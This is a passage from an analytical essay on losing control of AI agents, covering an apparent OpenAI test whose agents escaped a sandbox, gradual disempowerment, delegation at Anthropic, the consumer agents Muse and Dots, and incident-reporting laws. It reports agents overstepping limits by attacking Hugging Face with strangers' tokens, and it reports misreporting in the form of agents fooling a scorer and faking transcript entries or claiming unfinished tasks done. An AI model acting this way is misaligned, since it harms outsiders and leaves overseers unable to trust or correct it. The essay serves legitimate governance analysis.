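Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argued in the same AIhub discussion that the agents were rogue "in some sense", because people can lose the ability to stop software that persists on other machines. He also thinks OpenAI had poor monitoring and the wrong organisation for the work. He says engineers have learned from decades of experience with safety-critical systems that every automated system needs people around it to watch for failures.

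Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on what it knew, what it could have done and what a reasonable company would have done in its place. Legal liability is a further question. Whether OpenAI lost control is also a separate question, which depends on what the agents did and whether anyone could direct or stop them at the time. A company might lose control through bad luck despite taking care, or carelessly run an unmonitored test in which nothing goes wrong.

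The two questions are still connected, because OpenAI was negligent only if it should have expected its agents to exceed their limits. Newport calls the company reckless partly because its staff had reason to expect this. Buckley, who objects to the word "rogue", says in Governance Intelligence that assumptions about containment should be "much stronger than our assumptions about model obedience". If agents reliably stayed within their instructions, a weak sandbox would have been a much smaller fault.

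## The view that control passes away gradually through delegation

The views described so far are about whether a particular event, such as a deleted file, a break-in or a test that nobody watched, counts as a loss of control. On another view, people can lose control even if every agent follows its instructions. They hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they no longer understand the decisions or taking them back would be too disruptive. If this is right, there may be no single escape or accident that marks when people lost control.

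This is passive loss of control. The vending-machine owner took a small step toward it by no longer reading the records. Uuk and colleagues, summarising the *International AI Safety Report*, name competitive pressure as one reason people delegate important decisions in this way. Their own review of 19 empirical studies leaves out passive loss of control. Laboratory tests of a model could not reveal much about it anyway, because most of the change happens in the organisation that uses the model.

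### From competition to dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The more important reason, it argues, is that both depend on people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

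Competition might start the process at, for example, a firm with a few hundred vending machines. A rival lets its agent change prices and suppliers without approval, so the rival reacts faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant, perhaps fatal, disadvantage. Agents are also cheap to copy, whereas a human buyer takes years to train, and employing one means dealing with payroll taxes and employment law.

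The firm therefore delegates by dropping the approval step, first for small orders and later for large ones. This is easy to defend because the agent has a good record. Going back to close supervision soon becomes unrealistic because the agent makes far more decisions than the staff could review.

The firm then becomes dependent, as its experienced buyers retire and it trains nobody to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, sometimes well before it can. This may be the paper's most useful idea for a single organisation, because it explains how a decision that was easy to reverse at first can be very hard to reverse a few years later.

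Finally, the firm loses the ability to correct the agent. The owner comes to suspect that the agent's contracts are bad, but nobody at the firm can tell whether they are. The owner can still switch the agent off, but that would leave the machines empty, which the owner can't afford.

One firm in this position is hardly a catastrophe, since its customers can go elsewhere and a regulator can step in. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the larger claim that these outside corrections would weaken at the same time. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less answerable to them, and the same might happen to a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Attempts to help could shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, their incomes recover, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs much from them. Kulveit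 and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, even if no AI system tries to take power.

They also explain why people might not notice. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Anyone relying on wages as a warning sign would feel reassured for much of the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version with a more visible ending, in which small disruptions wear away much of society's ability to cope before a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

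The argument depends on a long series of steps, most of them theoretical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The first step also looks weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Slow firms lose out to competitors, but so do firms whose unsupervised agents make mistakes such as giving away games consoles and ordering live fish. A firm gains by dropping review only if the resulting mistakes cost it less than the reviewers did. That is probably true of many small, frequent decisions, but much less often of rare and expensive ones.

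### Russell's transition without a sharp edge

In a podcast interview, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the phrase "loss-of-control transition" for the stage at which an AI system is capable enough to achieve its objectives, whatever they are, so that "we no longer have a say in what happens". He adds that "these are not sharp transitions". Gardels quotes him at length in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, an article for the magazine Noema.

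The headline implies that this transition has begun, and Gardels writes that in Russell's view AI has now crossed the threshold, but Russell is not quoted as saying so. He describes an earlier transition, "much more difficult to perceive", which comes when the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says we may have passed this earlier point, and he attributes the judgement to others: "Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point."

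We have passed the earlier point if we expect to lose control before we find a solution, for example if loss of control is five years away and a solution is ten years away. This could still be reversed if companies slowed down or researchers made a breakthrough, so passing the point is a reason for alarm but not yet a loss of control.

Russell also describes a different mechanism, in which an AI system gets its way because it is so capable. This is closer to active loss of control than the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people give up control voluntarily. Both accounts give the same reason why nobody stops. Russell says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said this year that they want to stop, but will do so only if everyone else does. One chief executive told him that governments would not step in until there was a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

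### How much Anthropic has delegated

AI companies are a good place to look for delegation because they have the newest models and the strongest reasons to use them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that these companies publish how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power.

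According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

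To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated they were. Claude therefore did much of the work of measuring how much Anthropic had delegated to it. The grades may still be right, but a company worried about passive loss of control would want people to grade a sample independently.

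There is some outside evidence that the work matters. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

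*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down during those weeks. This is roughly what *Gradual Disempowerment* would predict. Amodei was asking for a coordinated slowdown, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on has little reason to slow down alone.

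The 26% figure doesn't measure how well people understood the work that Claude led or how much of it they checked, and it is weak evidence of how important that work was. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objects that the "fraction of work done by AIs" doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If agents make it easy to run thousands of minor experiments, their share of the work will rise even if people still make every important choice. The share of code that AI writes has the same weakness. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have very little value.

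### How often people say no

Direct evidence of how often people reject what agents propose would be more informative, but there is little of it. Anthropic's oversight figures mostly describe software checking software. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its real-time monitor had blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of these go to a person.

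Those 50 are only part of the human review at Anthropic, since engineers presumably read and reject a good deal of Claude's work as part of their jobs. Nobody has published how much. The low rate of blocking is also hard to interpret, because the agents may rarely do anything dangerous or the monitor may miss a lot.

Some organisations still reject work done by AI. In November, the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that "none met our employee standard", including the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. The people who set that standard presumably knew the work well, and an organisation risks losing that knowledge when it stops training people to do the job.

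### The case that organisations can keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea that people will gradually lose control of AI. They regard AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption, which happen on different timescales. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even though new methods may arrive quickly, which would give institutions time to adapt.

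They also expect people to keep control because a growing part of their work will be controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues predict almost the reverse, since they treat supervision as a cost that competition will remove. The disagreement is partly about whether customers, insurers and courts will make firms pay for their agents' mistakes, which would make supervision worth its cost.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November post announcing a new research organisation. They now stress that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected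 the research papers that frontier agents produced in their tests.

The post is less reassuring than the 2025 essay in one respect, because it says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". It makes no direct argument about control, but if institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, we can't safely assume that they will keep control without it.

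Anthropic's figures, which rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, are a problem for the argument from slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that an AI company is the easiest possible case, with expert staff and a lot of work that computers can check, and that a hospital or a tax office would take far longer. This is a good reply about society as a whole, but slow adoption offers little protection at the AI companies themselves, where a loss of control might do the most damage.

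### Telling useful delegation from lost control

Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Either measure could rise for good reasons, so neither alone would show harmful displacement.

A more direct test is for an organisation to switch off its agents in one department for a week and see whether the staff can still do the essential work, even if more slowly. None of Anthropic's three measures covers this. But dependence alone isn't loss of control, since most offices can't work without electricity and the power company doesn't control them.

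The organisation would also have to find out whether its people can still judge and redirect the agents' work. If reviewers approve 99% of proposals, the agents may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading. To help tell which, the organisation could plant serious errors among the proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. A firm that can't run without agents is dependent on them, but it is still in control if its reviewers catch the errors and it could move to another supplier. If the reviewers approve the errors, the firm has lost its oversight, though it may be able to recover it while it still employs people who know the work.

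Companies could also agree on limits before they reach them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only when they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors unsupervised. Common limits might ease the competitive pressure. But the measure leaves out what a model learns in later training, as Kaplan notes. It also concerns the model's ability, so it would not show how much a company had come to rely on the model.

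It can also be hard to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. If outside experts with unusual access can't say for certain whether a company has crossed a threshold set in advance, it will be much harder to notice the crossing of one that nobody has set.

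OpenAI had not lost control in July if the test is whether an organisation can manage without its agents. It could still shut down the research models involved and accept a delay to its own training plans.

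## The view that an experiment ends where people have not agreed to it

A doctor who gives patients an untested drug without asking them does wrong, even if the drug works and the doctor could stop the treatment at any moment. Some people would judge AI agents the same way. On this view, if the people exposed to an agent did not agree to take part, a company can't defend what happened to them as an experiment, however well it controlled the agent.

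### Products as experiments on society

Philosophers of technology have long argued that introducing a new technology is an experiment. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental, but a bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. After fifty years of nuclear power, engineers knew a lot about running reactors but very little about storing the waste for 10,000 years.

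Van de Poel is responding to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much may depend on it that it is hard to change. Better prediction helps only up to a point, because some effects will surprise everyone. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing technologies in small steps, watching the effects and making corrections. Any new technology will be an experiment on society, but people can choose whether to run it deliberately and responsibly.

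People are inconsistent about this. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) points out that nobody made Apple study the social effects of the iPhone before selling it, whereas a company with a new cancer drug would have faced a decade of trials.

On this account, the experiment continues on a much larger scale after an agent is released to the public, and the company has less control over the conditions. The *Editors’ Overview* of a journal issue on the subject reports Kroes's argument that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning in experiments on society. It also reports Schiaffonati's distinction between control that relies on anticipating what will happen and control that people exercise after a technology is in use. A closed test of an agent can rely mainly on anticipation, but the maker of a consumer agent will have to exercise much of its control after release.

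Van de Poel says only that an experiment without consent may be unacceptable, not that it stops being an experiment. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper about biofuels, gives the stricter claim some support. It observes that the word "experiment" suggests that somebody can cancel or adjust it, or that people can withdraw. If the people affected can't withdraw and nobody else can stop what is happening to them, calling it an experiment makes it sound more respectable than it is.

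### How far Dots and Muse reach

Two consumer agents launched in September 2026 show how large such an experiment can become. Meta (2026) says its agent, Muse, can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and can continue after the user closes the app. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), citing Meta's earnings call, reports that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it every day. Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years.

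OpenAI's rival product is Dots. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot can connect to "over 4,000 apps". When its user hasn't given it a task, a dot reads the connected apps for ways to help. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

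### Containment, monitoring, stopping and scaling

Van de Poel sets out 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, based on principles of medical ethics and codes for research with human subjects. One is that developers should first learn what they can by other reasonable means, such as laboratory tests. A closed capability test therefore prepares for the social experiment and should not be part of it. If agents escape from the test, the social experiment begins by accident, before anyone has prepared for it.

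Another condition is that experimenters contain risks as far as reasonably possible. It is reasonable to expect strict containment in a closed test, because an agent can show that it is able to attack a computer without accessing anyone else's. OpenAI's July test did not meet this condition, because the agents could reach the internet through Artifactory.

A consumer agent can't meet the same standard, because it has to contact other people to do things like book a table. Meta instead runs each Muse on a separate machine with a second agent, the Sentinel, which must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. These checks may stop many harmful messages. But each Sentinel works on one user's machine, so it may not detect that thousands of other agents are sending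 the same reasonable request to one small business.

Monitoring has a similar gap. In a closed test, the developer can monitor everything the agents do, although OpenAI did not do so in July. Muse gives its user a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, but the people it writes to don't get one. Van de Poel is concerned with effects on society as well as on the user.

He also wants monitoring to respect privacy, which may be hard to combine with watching for wider harm. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts everything on the machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta can't read it. Users will have good reason to want this, but Meta could then find it harder to learn how Muse treats other people.

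Van de Poel requires that an experiment can be stopped and that the people running it are willing to stop it. OpenAI could have halted its test on 27 June, but its on-call staff decided that this was unnecessary. A Muse user can disconnect a service at any time, and Meta could presumably withdraw the product, but neither step would recall an email already sent. Buyers get free returns on eligible purchases through Meta's payment partner, which partly meets van de Poel's condition that harm should be reversible or compensated. Meta describes no equivalent for the people Muse contacts on a user's behalf.

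Companies may also become less willing to stop a product as it grows. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that the company would now focus on expanding Muse, increasing its revenue and reducing its computing costs, according to Сизов. A company with those plans would need a very good reason to switch Muse off.

Gradual scaling is supposed to keep early mistakes small and give people time to learn from them. OpenAI did the opposite when it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July with runs involving tens of thousands of agents. It was more careful with Dots. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why only the most expensive subscription included Dots at first. Altman answered that they needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. This is close to what van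 de Poel recommends.

However, OpenAI attributed the wider release in December largely to efficiency, which doesn't show how Dots affect outsiders. It also said that early users had helped to make Dots more reliable, presumably for the users themselves. Muse began in one country, but Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, contrasts Meta's decision to go straight to the mass market with OpenAI's decision to start with paying subscribers. Reaching 10 million accounts in six weeks leaves little time to learn from one stage before the next.

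### Whose agreement counts

A closed test involves nobody outside the company, so the company needs no outsider's permission. This is one of the main ethical advantages of containment, and the company loses it when containment fails. On the strict view, OpenAI's work with its agents had stopped being a legitimate experiment by 26 May, when the agents used strangers' access tokens. Nobody had asked those people for permission, and they would hardly have agreed.

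Consumer agents are harder to judge because at least one person has agreed. The user chooses which apps to connect and sets limits, and Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. But it isn't clear how informed this agreement is. Van de Poel observes that the information a rational person would need before agreeing may not exist for a technology this new. Even experts can be surprised by what an agent does. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, let an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw access her email, and that it deleted files from her Mac.

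The company that runs the agent has also agreed, but it has no authority to agree for anyone else, including strangers. Meta's launch statement describes only the user's consent. In one of its examples, a Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of the user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations. The user has allowed this, but the friends may not know that an AI system holds a note about their health or religion.

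It would be silly to demand consent for every contact of this kind. Reynar repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten, prepared it and, after he approved it, sent it to a publication. The publication had not agreed to deal with an AI agent, but it had presumably agreed to pay its contributor, and an invoice from a human assistant would have been just as unremarkable. People who publish an email address or open a shop accept some contact from strangers, whatever software the strangers use.

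Other people can set limits on this implied consent. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. An agent that books through Resy anyway acts against an explicit refusal, even if its user approved the booking. People may also agree to one use of their material and not to another. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta let users apply AI editing to photographs that others had posted publicly on Instagram, without requiring explicit permission. Many Instagram users were outraged, although they had chosen to make their pictures public.

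Resy can enforce its refusal, but a private person who receives email mostly can't, and may not be able to tell which messages an agent wrote. Van de Poel's condition that people can withdraw therefore protects users and large companies far better than it protects everyone else.

### An experiment whose participants knew

Researchers can study agents with real tools without involving unsuspecting people. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail. The team used OpenClaw to run six agents on two private servers of the chat service Discord. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated virtual machine, an email account and memory that lasted between conversations. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite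 their own instructions.

Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a "non-owner", with no authority over it. Some participants behaved normally, while others impersonated people, tried to manipulate the agents or gave them tasks that would waste resources.

The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, and it did not properly check that the secret was gone. The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge the sender of an email.

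These cases show what can happen but not how often. The participants were looking for failures, and finding one was enough for a case. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the software for scheduled work was faulty. Dots and Muse act unprompted much more often, run on newer models and have checks that these agents lacked, so the results do not apply directly to them.

They still bear on consent, because the owner's permission is supposed to determine what an agent does, and it means much less if the agent will obey someone else who asks. An inbox also contains messages from other people, so a leak can expose people who never chose to use an agent. Shapira and colleagues also judge that their agents could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. This is a good argument for having a separate check decide when an agent must ask for approval, as Meta and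 OpenAI do.

The participants in this study were researchers who knew they were dealing with agents. Knowing this made the study fair to them, but it also means the study can't show how well agents treat people who don't know. Better design will not remove this limitation from studies of this kind. At some point developers can learn more only by letting agents deal with the public, which is why van de Poel treats the release itself as an experiment.

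### Would any product pass?

If everyone affected had to agree in advance, hardly any technology could go on sale. Van de Poel makes this objection himself. A company often can't identify everyone a product will affect, and even if it could, any one of them could veto the product, however large the benefit to everyone else. The risks of a drug trial usually fall on the patients who volunteered, but an explosion at a chemical plant harms whoever lives nearby, so the neighbours can't each choose their own level of risk.

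A strict test would also fail to separate dangerous products from ordinary ones. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* points out that being experimental is a matter of degree, and that even a new bridge is somewhat experimental. If the bridge and the attack on Hugging Face both fail the test for lack of consent, we learn little about the attack from that result.

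One reply is that consent can be collective. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a group could consent on behalf of many people with similar interests and exposure to risk. Van de Poel finds this unclear. If the group must be unanimous, any one member can still veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still informed consent. He would replace individual consent with approval by "democratically legitimized bodies", perhaps a parliament or a regulator acting under its authority.

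A majority might approve something that is very bad for a few people, so van de Poel adds other conditions. Those affected should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, vulnerable people should have extra protection, and the hazards and benefits should be shared fairly. He regards all 16 conditions as obligations that a stronger moral reason can override, and warns against using them as a checklist.

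This version does distinguish the cases. A legislature could sensibly allow consumer agents to write to strangers, perhaps on condition that they identify themselves and respect refusals like Resy's. It is hard to imagine a legislature approving what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But a product can be legal without anyone having considered the people it affects, so legality alone isn't approval in van de Poel's sense.

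Consent is also different from control. A company could fully control an agent that pesters millions of people who never agreed to hear from it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the participants had agreed to take part, but some of the agents still did things their owners had not authorised. Missing consent is therefore a reason to say that a company has no right to continue, even when it could stop its agents at any moment.

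## Where laws and reporting rules place the line

People can't object to a test or protect themselves from it if nobody tells them about it. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July attack voluntarily, and most of what the public knows comes from what they published. California law already required AI companies to report their worst incidents to the state, but state officials concluded that the law did not cover this one.

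### Four kinds of incident in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

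- Compromised weights: somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
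- Loss of control: people lose control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law does not define loss of control, but whether an incident counts depends mostly on whether someone was injured. If a robot running on a frontier model ignored its operator and bruised a technician, the incident might have to be reported, since the law doesn't say how bad the injury must be. If hundreds of agents had administrator-level access to another company's servers but nobody was hurt, the incident would not count under this heading.

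A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The ordinary report is short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, but from January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without names. If OpenAI had reported the attack and said nothing in public, people might have first heard of it months later, as part of a total in that summary.

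### Whether the deception rule covered the attack

Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in July and found it "far from clear" whether it applies.

They could not tell at the time whether the agents had tried to hide anything from OpenAI. METR has since found that many of the agents wanted to fool a scorer and that some put false entries in their own transcripts, so the case for deception is much stronger than it looked in July. OpenAI could still reply that a test scorer isn't part of its "controls or monitoring", and that the agents very rarely tried to deceive human overseers.

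The exemption for tests is a second difficulty. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exemption probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better. The exemption covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which is deceiving the developer, so it would protect a laboratory that deliberately tempted a model to lie to its overseers. It also applies only to the deception category, so if an agent escaped from a test and somebody died as a result, the developer would still have to report it.

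The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of one that kills 50 people. But the agents did carry out a cyber-attack without meaningful oversight, which is conduct that the law associates with catastrophe. The attack lacked only the scale of a catastrophe, and the requirement concerns risk, so the harm need not have happened. The law doesn't set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. On the evidence published in August, one could reasonably argue that OpenAI should have reported the attack, but its lawyers could easily have argued the opposite.

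California's reporting duty covers any frontier model that a developer has trained, so it makes no difference that OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the agents.

Arnold and Llerena also object, more generally, that these laws require a company to determine whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has increased, before it knows whether to report. The company may not know either until somebody has investigated. They would rather require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose failures of safety or security. Loss of control and deception would each be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators revise the list and demand further details after a serious event.

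### What California's officials have said

At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. Snow testified more than two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their detailed accounts, which contain the best public evidence of deception. The intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

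Mission Local also reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. A company can break SB 53 without having a reportable incident. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it bars them from making materially misleading statements about how they follow it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had failed to keep its own commitments when it released an earlier coding model.

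*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing SB 53, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. By that standard, the threshold is much too high. The attack on Hugging Face has probably taught policymakers more about these risks than any other event of the year, yet state officials thought OpenAI had no duty to report it.

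Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill included outside audits and a kill switch, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, for signs such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned in the same article that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might also be necessary. A monitoring rule would have applied to the July tests, on which OpenAI had not run its chain-of-thought monitors.

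Newsom has since moved in the same direction, ordering state agencies in September to draw up safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, would expand incident reporting, require independent checks during training as well as at release, and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

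### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July. The legislature rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law, and both list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois uses the same definition. If the attack on Hugging Face falls outside one of these laws, it presumably falls outside all three.

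The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mainly in requiring faster reports. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to support a "reasonable belief" that it did, whichever comes first. This makes it harder for a company to delay its report by putting off a conclusion. Both laws require a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life.

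Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office as having broad power to make rules, unlike its counterpart in California. The office might use that power to clarify what counts as deception or as a developer's monitoring. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the new office has begun registering large developers and that the attorney general announced a dedicated team in November to enforce the law.

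### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

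This covers more than the American laws do, since harm to property need only be serious, and nobody has to be injured.

Whether a company must report such an incident depends on what it makes. One set of rules in the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components of regulated products or systems used in the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent taking a hacking test is very unlikely to be high-risk.

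Another set of rules requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that begin when a company learns of its model's involvement. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

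The attack fits the five-day category well, because gaining administrator-level access to several of a company's clusters is surely a serious breach. OpenAI could answer that the Code is voluntary and that the Act's own list of results does not mention cyber-attacks. It would then have to argue that the harm to Hugging Face's property, and to anyone whose data the agents read, was not serious.

Public release matters much more under the Act than under California law, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but only about 5% of the agents ran on it. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The Act's research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and nobody at OpenAI had planned for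 the agents to reach the real world. The strongest argument for a duty to report is therefore that some of the attacking agents ran on Sol.

OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Counting from that date, the rules would have worked as follows:

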